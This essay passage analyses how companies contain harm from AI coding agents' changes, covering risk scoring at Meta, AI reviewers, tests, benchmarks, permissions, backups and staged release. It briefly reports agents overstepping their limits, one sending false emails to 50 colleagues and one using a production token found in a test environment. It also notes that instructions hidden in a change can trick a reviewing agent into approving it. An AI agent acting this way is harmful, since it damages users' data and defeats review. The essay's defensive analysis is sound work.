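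Suppose p is 5%, c is 40% and the gate takes a quarter of a day. The gate then saves time overall only if a typical error would take more than 12.5 days of work to put right. A misplaced button that takes an hour to fix falls far below that, so OpenAI's approach is right for such changes. If the shop has to spend 60 days reconstructing deleted baskets and settling disputes, the gate avoids 1.2 days of work on average, nearly five times as long as the gate takes.

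A mistake is hard to correct when the harm remains after the code is fixed, as with deleted data, published secrets, payments to the wrong person and sent messages. Boonstra asked an agent to create a button, and the agent then clicked it, which sent false emails to 50 colleagues. She could not unsend them by repairing the program. A mistake is also hard to correct when nobody notices it, because even a team that can fix anything in five minutes loses the time before it finds out. Ronacher describes an invented case in which an agent, unable to read a settings file, lets the program carry on with default settings. The team finds out two hours later, after the program has written incorrect records to the database.

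The people who wait for review are often not the people who suffer from a mistake. A team working on a tool for its own use experiences both the wait and the harm, so it can weigh them sensibly. When the users are hospital patients, the developers feel all of W and very little of R, so their sense that review takes too long is a poor guide to whether it is worthwhile.

### Sorting changes by risk

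Monperrus and Ronacher both want people to look at the dangerous changes, but those changes have to be found first. Meta has published the most detailed work on finding them. Its Diff Risk Score estimates the chance that a proposed change (a "diff") will cause a serious incident. Meta used the score to hold back the riskiest changes during sensitive periods, such as the days around Black Friday. A change could go ahead once the period ended, its author made it safer or a manager accepted a reason for an exception.

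*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of calculating the risk that a code change would cause a serious incident. Meta's existing model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, based on facts such as the size of the change, the number of files, past incidents in those files and how many changes the author had already merged. The best alternative was a language model that Meta had trained on its past changes, which read each change's title, testing plan and code. The researchers ran both models on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused serious incidents.

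| Changes held | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, language model | Changes held per incident caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The last column is a calculation from their figures. A random selection would hold 594 changes for each incident caught, so the language model does much better than chance among the changes it ranks riskiest. But going from 10% to 50% means holding about 72,000 more changes to catch 141 more incidents, or 514 for each one, which is barely better than choosing at random. The model identifies a small dangerous group and a large safe one well, but it is much less useful for the changes in between.

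A change counts as "caught" here if the model would have held it. A reviewer would still have had to find the fault, and reviewers had presumably missed many of these faults once already, because Meta's changes normally go through peer review before release. If a second review found a third of the faults, holding the riskiest 10% of changes would prevent about 14% of incidents, not 42%.

Results from actual use are encouraging but hard to interpret. Meta used to stop most changes during the winter holidays, but in the winter of 2023 it held only the 16% that its model scored as riskiest. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) reports that 42% more changes went in than the year before, while outages fell by 52%. Outages per change therefore fell by about two-thirds, though other things at Meta may also have changed between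 the two winters. Meta (2025) has since said that the risk score allowed it to eliminate major code freezes.

A randomised trial gives better evidence on how people respond to a model's warnings. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 15,000 changes at Meta, all from the riskiest 5%. A random group of these changes got an extra, automatically chosen reviewer who knew the files. Authors who tried to merge without that reviewer's approval saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason. With the extra reviewer, reviewers commented more and authors revised more. The share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold rose by 9.56%, and reviewing took only 0.45% longer.

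People respond to the warnings, and the delay was tiny. It is less clear whether users were any safer, because the same model issued the warnings and scored the improvement, and an edit can lower a score without removing the fault. At the rate in Abreu and colleagues' data, 15,000 changes of this kind would cause about 130 incidents, which is too few to detect a modest improvement reliably.

Meta also uses the score to decide which code changes can skip human review. Its RADAR system, which Adams and colleagues describe, first excludes sensitive code, then checks the risk score, and then has a language model review the change. The model must rate the change safe with high confidence and find no warning signs. By default, human-written changes must be among the safest 5%, while changes from trusted automated tasks, such as removing unused code, need only be in the safest half. RADAR had reviewed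 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them.

Changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and people reverted them a third as often. This doesn't mean that automatic review is 50 times safer than human review, because RADAR handles changes that were unlikely to fail anyway. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safer half of all changes already caused about one-eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, and RADAR applies several more filters. Sending a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers would show what is lost without them. Experts at Meta did look through the incidents and, if an awkwardly worded footnote is read correctly, found none that a human reviewer would have caught. (The claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be literally true, since nothing can take less than no time. Perhaps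 human-reviewed changes took three or four times as long.)

RADAR treats automated tasks more strictly than people. Most of its agents' tasks qualify only with a 60-day record free of incidents. For people, Adams and colleagues list requirements such as a suitable role, a place on a team's emergency rota and, for interns, 60 days of employment, but they do not mention a record of safe changes. An engineer who had caused recent incidents could apparently still qualify if the change itself looked safe. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, ignores the author and scores only the code modifications, partly to avoid sensitive data and partly so that the method works on new projects. The score is meant to prompt a human review, not to block anything by itself.

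Leaving the author out of a change's score is fairer to people who work on difficult code, where everyone causes more incidents. But the score then can't distinguish between two similar-looking changes when only one author understood the system. Agents probably make this worse, because they give both changes the same tidy code and sensible testing plan.

### How good AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer's precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its recall is the share of real faults that it finds. Engineers notice poor precision immediately because false alarms waste their time. But the harm formula depends on recall, because d is the share of errors that the checks catch.

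*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) collects recent figures on how often AI reviewers' warnings are correct and how many bugs they catch. In one benchmark, about 49% of the warnings from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, were correct. In another, its rival Greptile caught 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit 44%. Anthropic reports that its engineers marked under 1% of its own tool's findings as incorrect. That is excellent precision, but it doesn't account for bugs the tool missed, and engineers may not mark every finding they disagree with.

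In the most useful test in Osmani's collection, an engineer ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. Of the 617 different places they flagged in the code, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. Osmani sensibly takes this as a reason to use two reviewers with different strengths.

The overlap of only a few per cent between tools is also a reason to doubt the high catch rates. If two tools each independently found 80% of the same set of faults, about two-thirds of the faults that either found would appear in both lists. An overlap this small means that either each tool misses most faults, or many of the flagged places are false alarms or matters of taste. In both cases, a clean report from one AI reviewer is weak evidence that a change is safe.

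An AI reviewer is still clearly better than no reviewer. At Anthropic, whose engineers know these risks better than most, the share of pull requests that got a substantive review rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI review tool. AI reviewers can also be strict, as the one in Vaid's experiment was with cheats.

People may read a change less carefully once an AI reviewer has approved it. Boonstra saw something similar on her team, where developers facing a constant stream of small requests from agents began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team now attaches an AI-written summary of the risks to every pull request to show reviewers where to look. This may help reviewers concentrate, but it may also lead them to overlook problems the summary doesn't mention.

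As an invented example, suppose a human reviewer working alone catches 50% of slips and an AI reviewer catches 60%. If they work independently, together they miss 20%. If the human relaxes and catches only 25%, they miss 30%, still far fewer than the 50% the human missed alone. Suppose the human also used to catch 20% of bad decisions by asking what a change was for, while the AI catches none because it accepts the request as given. If the relaxed human catches only 5% of these, the team misses 95% of bad decisions, up from 80%. The team would see fewer bugs and could easily conclude that review had improved.

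Monperrus discusses two further weaknesses. A reviewing agent may miss the same kinds of mistakes that a related model makes when writing code. He discusses this in connection with security flaws, and proposes having advanced models that specialise in security approve the code. Someone may also hide instructions in a change that persuade the reviewing agent to approve it, and he concedes that there is no complete defence against this. A merely careless engineer is unlikely to try it, but text copied into the code from elsewhere could contain such instructions.

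### What senior sign-off costs

Other companies could easily copy the rule that Amazon denies having adopted, under which senior engineers approve their juniors' AI-assisted changes. The rule assigns the most experienced people to the changes that seem most likely to be wrong, but it also uses up their time very quickly.

Suppose a senior engineer sets aside ten hours a week for sign-offs and spends half an hour on each, so she can handle 20 a week. Four juniors each send her three changes a week, for a total of 12. By the queue formula from earlier, a change takes an average of 1/(20 − 12) of a week to clear, or five working hours. If agents help the juniors produce 18 changes a week, the average rises to half a week. At 20 or more, the queue grows without limit unless she gives up more of her own work or reads less carefully.

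Suppose she instead reviews only the riskiest tenth of those 20 changes, which is two a week, and can spend an hour on each. Her ten hours would be enough for ten changes, so each takes an average of 1/(10 − 2) of a week, or five hours, including the wait. That is the same as before the juniors had agents, and each change gets twice as much attention. The other 18 go to colleagues or to an AI reviewer. Judging by Meta's figures, most of the changes that will cause incidents are among those 18, so the less senior reviewers still matter.

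Requiring senior sign-off on juniors' AI-written code also has practical problems. A junior can avoid the queue by not disclosing that an agent wrote the code, and the reviewer will often be unable to tell. The rule also misses confident senior engineers with bad ideas, because their changes need no sign-off. Its effect depends heavily on who signs. A senior teammate who knows the code is a more experienced peer reviewer, but approval from a busy director two levels up is much closer to the outside approval that did not reduce failure rates in *Accelerate*.

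Companies can avoid some of these problems by basing sign-off on what a change does. The online shop could require everyone, with or without an agent, to get a second person's approval for any program that deletes customers' records, whatever the risk score. These programs would be rare enough for the reviewer to spend an hour on each one and ask the other departments whether they still need the baskets.

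## Whether tests and release limits contain the harm

When agents submit four times as many changes, a test suite still runs the same checks on each one, usually within minutes, so testing looks more likely than human review to keep up. But a test only compares a program's behaviour with the behaviour somebody specified, and the specification may be wrong.

### A discount rule and its tests

Suppose the online shop advertises 10% off for customers who spend £100 or more. An engineer asks her agent for "10% off orders over £100". The agent writes a rule that takes 10% off any total greater than £100, along with two tests. They check that a £150 order costs £135 and an £80 order costs £80.

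Both tests pass, and they give the rule 100% coverage, meaning that together they run every line of it. But a customer who spends exactly £100 pays the full £100 instead of the advertised £90.

A colleague who has seen neither the code nor the engineer's request now writes a test from the advertisement. He guesses that many customers will aim for the threshold, so he tries an order of exactly £100 and expects it to cost £90. The program returns £100, so the test fails. If he had worked from the pull request's description, which repeats the words "over £100", he would probably have made the same mistake as the engineer. A second agent given the same request is not much more independent than the first.

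His test would not help if the offer itself were a bad decision. If the goods in a £150 order cost the shop £138, the shop loses £3 on every such order after the discount, even though the corrected rule matches the advertisement and every test passes.

Tests can catch a bad decision only if somebody has already written down what it would break. The refunds department could ask for a test that runs all the nightly programs, opens a dispute about a 60-day-old basket and checks that the basket is still there. The engineer's deletion program would fail that test even though she had never heard of the disputes.

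### Planting faults to test the tests

High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests would detect a fault. Mutation testing checks this directly by planting a small fault, called a mutant, in a copy of the program and running the tests. If all the tests still pass, they would miss the same fault in real code.

In the discount rule, the tool might change "greater than £100" to "greater than or equal to £100". The agent's two tests pass on both versions, which shows that neither test checks the boundary but not which version is right. If the engineer tells her agent to close the gap, the agent may well assume that the existing code is correct and add a test that checks that a £100 order costs £100. The suite now detects the planted change, but the existing rule is wrong, and anyone who corrects it later will break a test.

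*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models for the whole process. A model receives a description of a past privacy fault and writes a similar fault into Meta's code, creating a mutant. A second step discards mutants that seem to behave the same as the original. The model then writes a test that fails on the mutant and passes on the original.

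The system planted 9,095 faults that the existing tests missed, and classified 4,660 of them as changing the program's behaviour. It produced 571 new tests from these. A rule that kept only tests that increased line coverage would have discarded 277 of them, nearly half. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and judged 36% relevant to privacy. The acceptance rate suggests that the tests were useful, though a count of the real faults they later caught would be better evidence.

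All of these tests pass on the current code, so they protect it from future mistakes but can't expose existing ones. Meta has also tried tests that are supposed to fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the system, which infers the purpose of a proposed change from its code, title and summary. It lists mistakes that could be made in pursuing that purpose, plants each one in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and runs those tests on the new code. The system works overnight, and only on changes that a risk model has flagged.

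A test failure shows that the change altered some behaviour, but its author may have intended that. After filtering the failures, the researchers sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the altered behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused severe failures in production. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes.

This is among the most direct evidence that better tests prevent serious harm, because the researchers analysed each of the four cases in detail. But eight out of 41 measures the tests' precision rather than their recall, so nobody knows how many serious faults they missed. The method also relies on the code's author to recognise a mistake, and the shop's engineer would say yes if the system asked whether she meant to delete old baskets.

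### What tests agents' changes get

Most projects have nothing as elaborate as Meta's system. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests from agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines agents changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines. When existing tests pass on a pull request like that, they show at best that the agent hasn't broken something else.

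Agents don't seem to cause the thin coverage. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found no difference between agent-supported pull requests and people's in how much of the changed production code the tests covered. Within the same project, agent-supported pull requests changed test code more often. They added more tests but modified and deleted fewer existing ones.

It is hard to tell whether neglecting old tests is harmful. If a shop changes its discount and an agent adds new tests without updating the old ones, the test suite becomes cluttered and sometimes contradictory. But an agent that readily edits old tests might weaken one that correctly failed. A team could let agents add tests freely and require a person to approve any change to an existing test, though people would then do more of the maintenance.

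Reviewers don't appear to insist on tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that projects merged agents' pull requests at similar rates whether or not they included tests. Pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete, and some changes, such as corrections to documentation, need no tests, so the similar rates don't prove that reviewers were careless. More test files would not necessarily help. Xia and Miller found no significant link between the share of test files among a project's changes and the amount of later work that agents' code needed.

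### Passing tests and mergeable code

In the discount example, the agent wrote the tests itself. Agents can also write inadequate code that passes tests written by someone else, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests on each solution. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

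Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The share of all problems counted as solved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the grader's.

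The maintainers rejected some of the changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Such flaws add technical debt but may never affect a user. They rejected others because the change broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, and those would have been escaped errors if the tests had been the only check. METR emphasises that the models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

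The newest model METR used was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. Contamination probably doesn't explain METR's result, since a model that remembered the human solution would likely satisfy the maintainers as well as the tests.

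Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a solution. A solution that fails any of these "blockers" scores zero. Other solutions are scored on weighted criteria, including readability and style.

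One of their examples shows how code can work and still be unacceptable. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

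In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported scores of 50.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1. In late October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks whose model solutions change 89% more lines on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
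|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of attempts were acceptable, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The tasks are also deliberately difficult, and newer models have come out since October. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is somewhat reassuring that it published a benchmark on which its own model lost more than half its score.

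The choice of model makes more difference than version 1.1 suggested. Kimi K3 was about ten points behind Opus 5.5 on that version and is 28 points behind on version 2.0. A company that gives everyone a cheaper agent may see little difference on small, well-described jobs but a large one on broad changes with unstated requirements. Cognition added more criteria that test for unstated requirements. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug, and a thorough agent should fix both.

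Ordinary tests often leave out security as well. Endor Labs, which sells security software, reports in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that GPT-6 Astra passed the functional checks on 82.1% of tasks and the security checks on 34.1%. It therefore produced code that worked but failed the security checks on at least 48% of tasks.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, so those tests may reject a different but equally good solution. The company loses time when this happens but is otherwise unharmed, unless engineers get used to overriding failed tests.

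### Automated checks on design

Some of maintainers' objections can be turned into automatic checks. FrontierCode has a scope check that can limit which files an agent may touch and how many lines it may change. Another check runs the agent's new tests on the old code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed does not detect the bug. Any team could add this second check for bug fixes, and it needs no judgement from a reviewer.

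A team can write similar rules for the structure of a program. The shop might allow only the basket service to delete from the basket database, and reject any change that has another program do so. The engineer would then have to route the nightly deletion through the basket service, and the people who maintain that service might know about refunds. Other rules limit how complex a function may become, or how much code a change may duplicate.

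Such a rule is firmer than a written instruction in the configuration files that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, because a change that breaks the rule can't merge even if the agent ignores its instructions. But an agent can still satisfy the rule in unhelpful ways. If the limit is 50 lines per function, it can split a tangled 200-line function into four tangled pieces that are harder to follow than the original.

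Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* scores agents on measures of this type: verbosity and erosion, which it defines as a ratio of code bloat. It also reports how often their code passes at successive checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70.9% of checkpoints on the core checks but 14.3% by the strictest standard, and GPT-6 Astra passed 69.4% and 16.3%. A team that tested only the main function of each feature would think its agents were doing much better than they were. These results don't show that projects with complexity limits have fewer outages.

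### Permissions, live systems and backups

The checks described so far make errors less likely to get through. They do nothing to stop an agent that acts directly on a live system, and little to reduce the harm from an error that has already passed them. For those cases, a company needs limits that work even if nobody recognises the mistake.

Narrow permissions work by making some actions impossible. In the earlier example, an agent that took 500 actions a week with a login that could delete production data had an accident about every 20 weeks. If only ten of those actions need the power to delete, and the company gives the agent a read-only login for the other 490, the same error rate would cause an accident about once every 19 years. The real rate for those ten may be higher because they involve deletion, so a person should probably approve each one.

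A separate test environment protects production data only if production credentials can't be reached from it. At PocketOS, the agent working on a test task found a token that was valid in production. A company can check for this by trying to reach the production database from its test environment with every credential stored there, and all the attempts should fail.

Backups need the same separation. If the agent's login can delete the backups along with the data, the company effectively has one copy. It is safer to keep backups in a different account, where the ordinary system can add copies but nobody can delete one until a fixed period has passed.

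The length of that period matters because people notice bad decisions late. Suppose the shop's program deletes every basket older than 30 days on its first night, and a refunds clerk notices six weeks later. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, the oldest one dates from 12 days after the deletion, so the shop can't recover the baskets. If it keeps backups for 90 days, it can restore them all.

It could also delay deletion. The program could hide old baskets from customers and erase them 90 days later, so that a clerk who needed one could restore it in seconds. Railway adopted a 48-hour delay of this kind after the PocketOS accident. Two days is long enough for an accident that people notice at once, but far too short for the refunds problem. With a longer delay, the company has to store more data and may be breaking a promise, or a law, about erasing personal information.

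### Staged release in numbers

A fault that would harm a million users harms only 10,000 if the company releases the change to 1% of them first and catches it there. That is a hundredfold reduction, but only for faults the company catches at that stage. If it catches 90% of them and the rest go on to everybody, the average number of users harmed per fault is

0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 109,000.

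Average harm therefore falls about ninefold, and the faults that are missed cause more than 90% of what remains. Raising the share of faults caught from 90% to 99% would lower the average to 19,900. Halving the size of the first group instead would barely change the average.

Introducing staged release would reduce harm ninefold, almost cancelling the tenfold rise in escaped errors for the hypothetical engineer who got an agent and whose reviewers could no longer keep up. But if his company already used staged release when he wrote code by hand, it already had that reduction, and the harm he causes still rises tenfold.

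Rare faults are also hard to detect in a small first group. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, it produces ten extra error reports in a group of 10,000. If that group normally produces about 50 reports a day, the total varies by about seven from day to day by chance, so ten more could easily go unnoticed. At full release to a million customers, the fault adds 1,000 reports to the usual 5,000, which is obvious because chance variation is only about 71. The company can monitor the early group for longer or add a stage at 10% of customers, but both slow down every change.

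Faster output makes this delay more expensive. If each release has to spend one working day with the first group, and the company sends out one release at a time, it can make five a week. A team whose agents produce 20 changes a week must then put four in each release. If 5% of changes are faulty, the chance that a release contains at least one faulty change is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

Nearly one release in five has to be rolled back, which usually removes three sound changes as well. The team will be tempted to shorten the day between releases to an hour, just as reviewers are tempted to spend less time on each change when their queue grows.

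Automatic rollback shortens the harm from a fault that monitoring detects. The company sets a threshold, such as twice the normal rate of failed payments, and the release system restores the previous version when the rate crosses it. This might take five minutes when an engineer would have needed an hour. Choosing what to monitor is difficult because a fault that charges the wrong price may cause no failed payments, and customers who are charged too little are unlikely to complain.

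Both protections could fail against the shop's deletion program. If the company installs it on one server out of 100, that server may still have access to the whole basket database, in which case the program will delete everyone's old baskets on the first night. To limit the program to 1% of the baskets, the company would have to divide the release by customer instead of by server. Even then, the release would reach everyone before the refunds clerk noticed the problem, and rollback would come too late to save the baskets.

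Dormant faults, such as the one behind Microsoft's Exchange Online failure, can get through a staged release because they cause no trouble in the early stages. Microsoft might have found that defect by testing the servers under unusually heavy load, and working barriers between regions would have limited the failure's spread.

### Measured effects and sensible advice

| Limit | What it mainly lowers | Kind of evidence |
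|---|---|---|
| Tests written from an independent source | Chance of an escaped error | Reasoning |
| Tests aimed at planted faults | Chance of an escaped error | Engineers' acceptance at Meta |
| Tests built to fail on risky changes | Chance of an escaped error | Four severe failures prevented at Meta |
| Checks on scope, structure and complexity | Chance of later errors | Benchmarks |
| Narrow permissions, separate live systems | Chance of an accident, and its reach | Accident reports |
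| Small changes | Chance of an escaped error, and time to repair | Correlations |
| Protected backups, delayed deletion | Lasting damage | Accident reports |
| Staged release | Reach | Arithmetic, accident reports |
| Automatic rollback | Time to repair | Arithmetic |

Most of the measured effects are for tests, and most come from Meta, which has far more computing power and testing expertise than a typical company. The evidence for small changes is correlational, like the link the Financial Conduct Authority found between major changes and incidents. Major changes are also harder, so cutting one into ten pieces would not necessarily halve the risk, though it would at least make the faulty piece easier to find.

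Weak evidence matters less for some of these limits than for others. For example, no trial is needed to show that a login without permission to delete can't delete anything. But it is uncertain how much of a company's total harm comes from deletions, compared with wrong prices, slow pages and leaked data, and a few famous accidents aren't enough to determine this.

Companies can measure some of this by testing their release systems with deliberate faults, as mutation testing does for test suites. An engineer can plant a harmless fault in a release, such as a page that fails to load for staff, and time how long the system takes to detect it and roll back. Engineers can also try to restore last month's database from the backups, using only the access that would remain after an agent had deleted everything its login could reach.
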